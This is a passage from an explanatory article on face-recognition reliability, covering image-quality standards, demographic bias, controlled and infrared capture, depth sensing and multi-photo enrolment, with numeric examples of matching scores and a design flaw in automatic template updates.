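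Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports a third, much less favourable result, from research released by the US Department of Homeland Security. Busch objects that the size of the study's dataset and its choice of matching systems, from 15 vendors, make it less relevant to OFIQ's users, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*. Both sides may be right, because a quality check has few errors to prevent when the system already matches nearly every photo, but many when the system is weaker or the camera is worse.

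The clearest measured gain from turning away bad photos still comes from the experiment with unrecognisable faces. Turning away such photos more than halved false rejections at a strict threshold, but the images were far worse than those a staffed passport office would produce.

Quality checks can also be unfair. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested every measure in the standard across age, gender and skin tone and found bias that needs attention in some of the algorithms. Exposure is an obvious risk, since a measure based on brightness can misclassify dark skin as poor lighting, and the person may then be asked for another photo unnecessarily. The developers plan to improve the under-exposure measure in OFIQ 2.0.

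Controlled capture standardizes the conditions in which photos are taken and leaves the network unchanged. In the earlier example of the two-part embedding with b = 0.7, the owner in new light scored 0.3 and a stranger in the enrolment light scored 0.7. If all photos have the same light, the owner scores 1 and every stranger scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 now separates them, but the old threshold of 0.4 would accept everyone. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using photos from the controlled setting, and the false rejections return if the lighting changes. Police cannot control the lighting when a security camera films a suspect.

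### Infrared light and depth

A device can also light the face with its own infrared lamp. The lamp sits next to the camera, so it lights the face from the same direction every time, and a filter over the sensor blocks visible light. To remove any infrared light already in the room, the device can take one picture with the lamp on and one with it off, then subtract the second from the first. Because light adds up, the result shows the face as lit by the lamp alone.

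Suppose the room's lamp adds 40 to the pixel values on Maya's left cheek and 5 to those on her right, and the device's lamp adds 100 to each. The values are 140 and 105 in the first picture, taken with the device's lamp on, and 40 and 5 in the second, taken with it off. Subtracting the second picture from the first leaves 100 for each cheek, wherever the room's lamp stands. In strong sunlight, the pixels may reach their maximum even with the device's lamp off, and then subtraction recovers nothing.

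Depth sensors, such as the one in Face ID, also measure the shape of the face, which doesn't depend on lighting, although a smile changes it. Apple's figure of about one false match in a million covers the whole product, so it doesn't measure the separate contributions of infrared light and depth. The method also needs a reference from a similar sensor, and passport photos and mugshots contain no depth measurements.

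### Enrolling in several conditions

A user can make up for some of a network's weakness by enrolling several times in different light. One way to combine the photos is to average their embeddings and scale the result back to length 1. With n photos, each in a different light, the two-part embedding gives these scores:

- owner in one of the enrolled lights: √(a + b/n)
- owner in a new light: a / √(a + b/n)
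- stranger in one of the enrolled lights: (b/n) / √(a + b/n)

For the poor network with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7:

| Lights at enrolment | Owner, enrolled light | Owner, new light | Stranger, enrolled light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

When the owner enrolls with photos taken in four different lights, a threshold of 0.4 accepts her even in a new light and rejects the stranger. The average keeps her face, which all the photos share, and dilutes the differences in lighting. Four photos taken in the same light would give the same result as the first row.

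Another remedy is to store the owner's photos separately and use the highest score from any of them. The owner then scores 1 in any lighting that the stored photos cover, but the stranger still scores 0.7 in the same lighting. Every extra photo also gives strangers another chance to match.

Real systems benefit less from extra photos than this model suggests. Kim and colleagues compared surveillance video with either one good photo of each person or several from different viewpoints. Their network ranked the right person first in 65.3 percent of searches with one photo and 66.3 percent with several. With a strict threshold, its success rate was slightly lower with several photos, at 50.9 percent compared with 51.7. An older network, PFE, gained more from the extra photos, rising from 50.2 to 53.6 percent without a threshold and from 31.9 to 36.0 percent with one. A good network may already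 handle most changes of viewpoint, in which case extra photos would add little. However, the extra photos were chosen for viewpoint, so the result doesn't show how much varied lighting would help.

Automatic updates like those of Face ID help a device keep recognizing its owner as they age or grow a beard, but they can also add another person's face to the stored data. Suppose a son scores 0.35 against his mother's stored embedding, just below a threshold of 0.4, and then enters her passcode. If the phone mixes his face into the embedding at a weight of one tenth, he scores 0.44 the next time and can unlock the phone without the passcode. His mother still scores above 0.99, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

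If the phone also learns from faces it accepts, each later unlock by the son can move the stored embedding further towards his face. A safer design keeps the original enrolment and adds a new capture only if it also matches the original. The son would still score 0.35 against the original, so the phone would discard his picture. The same rule would also reject captures of the owner in light too different from that of the first enrolment, which is a reason to enrol in several lights from the start.
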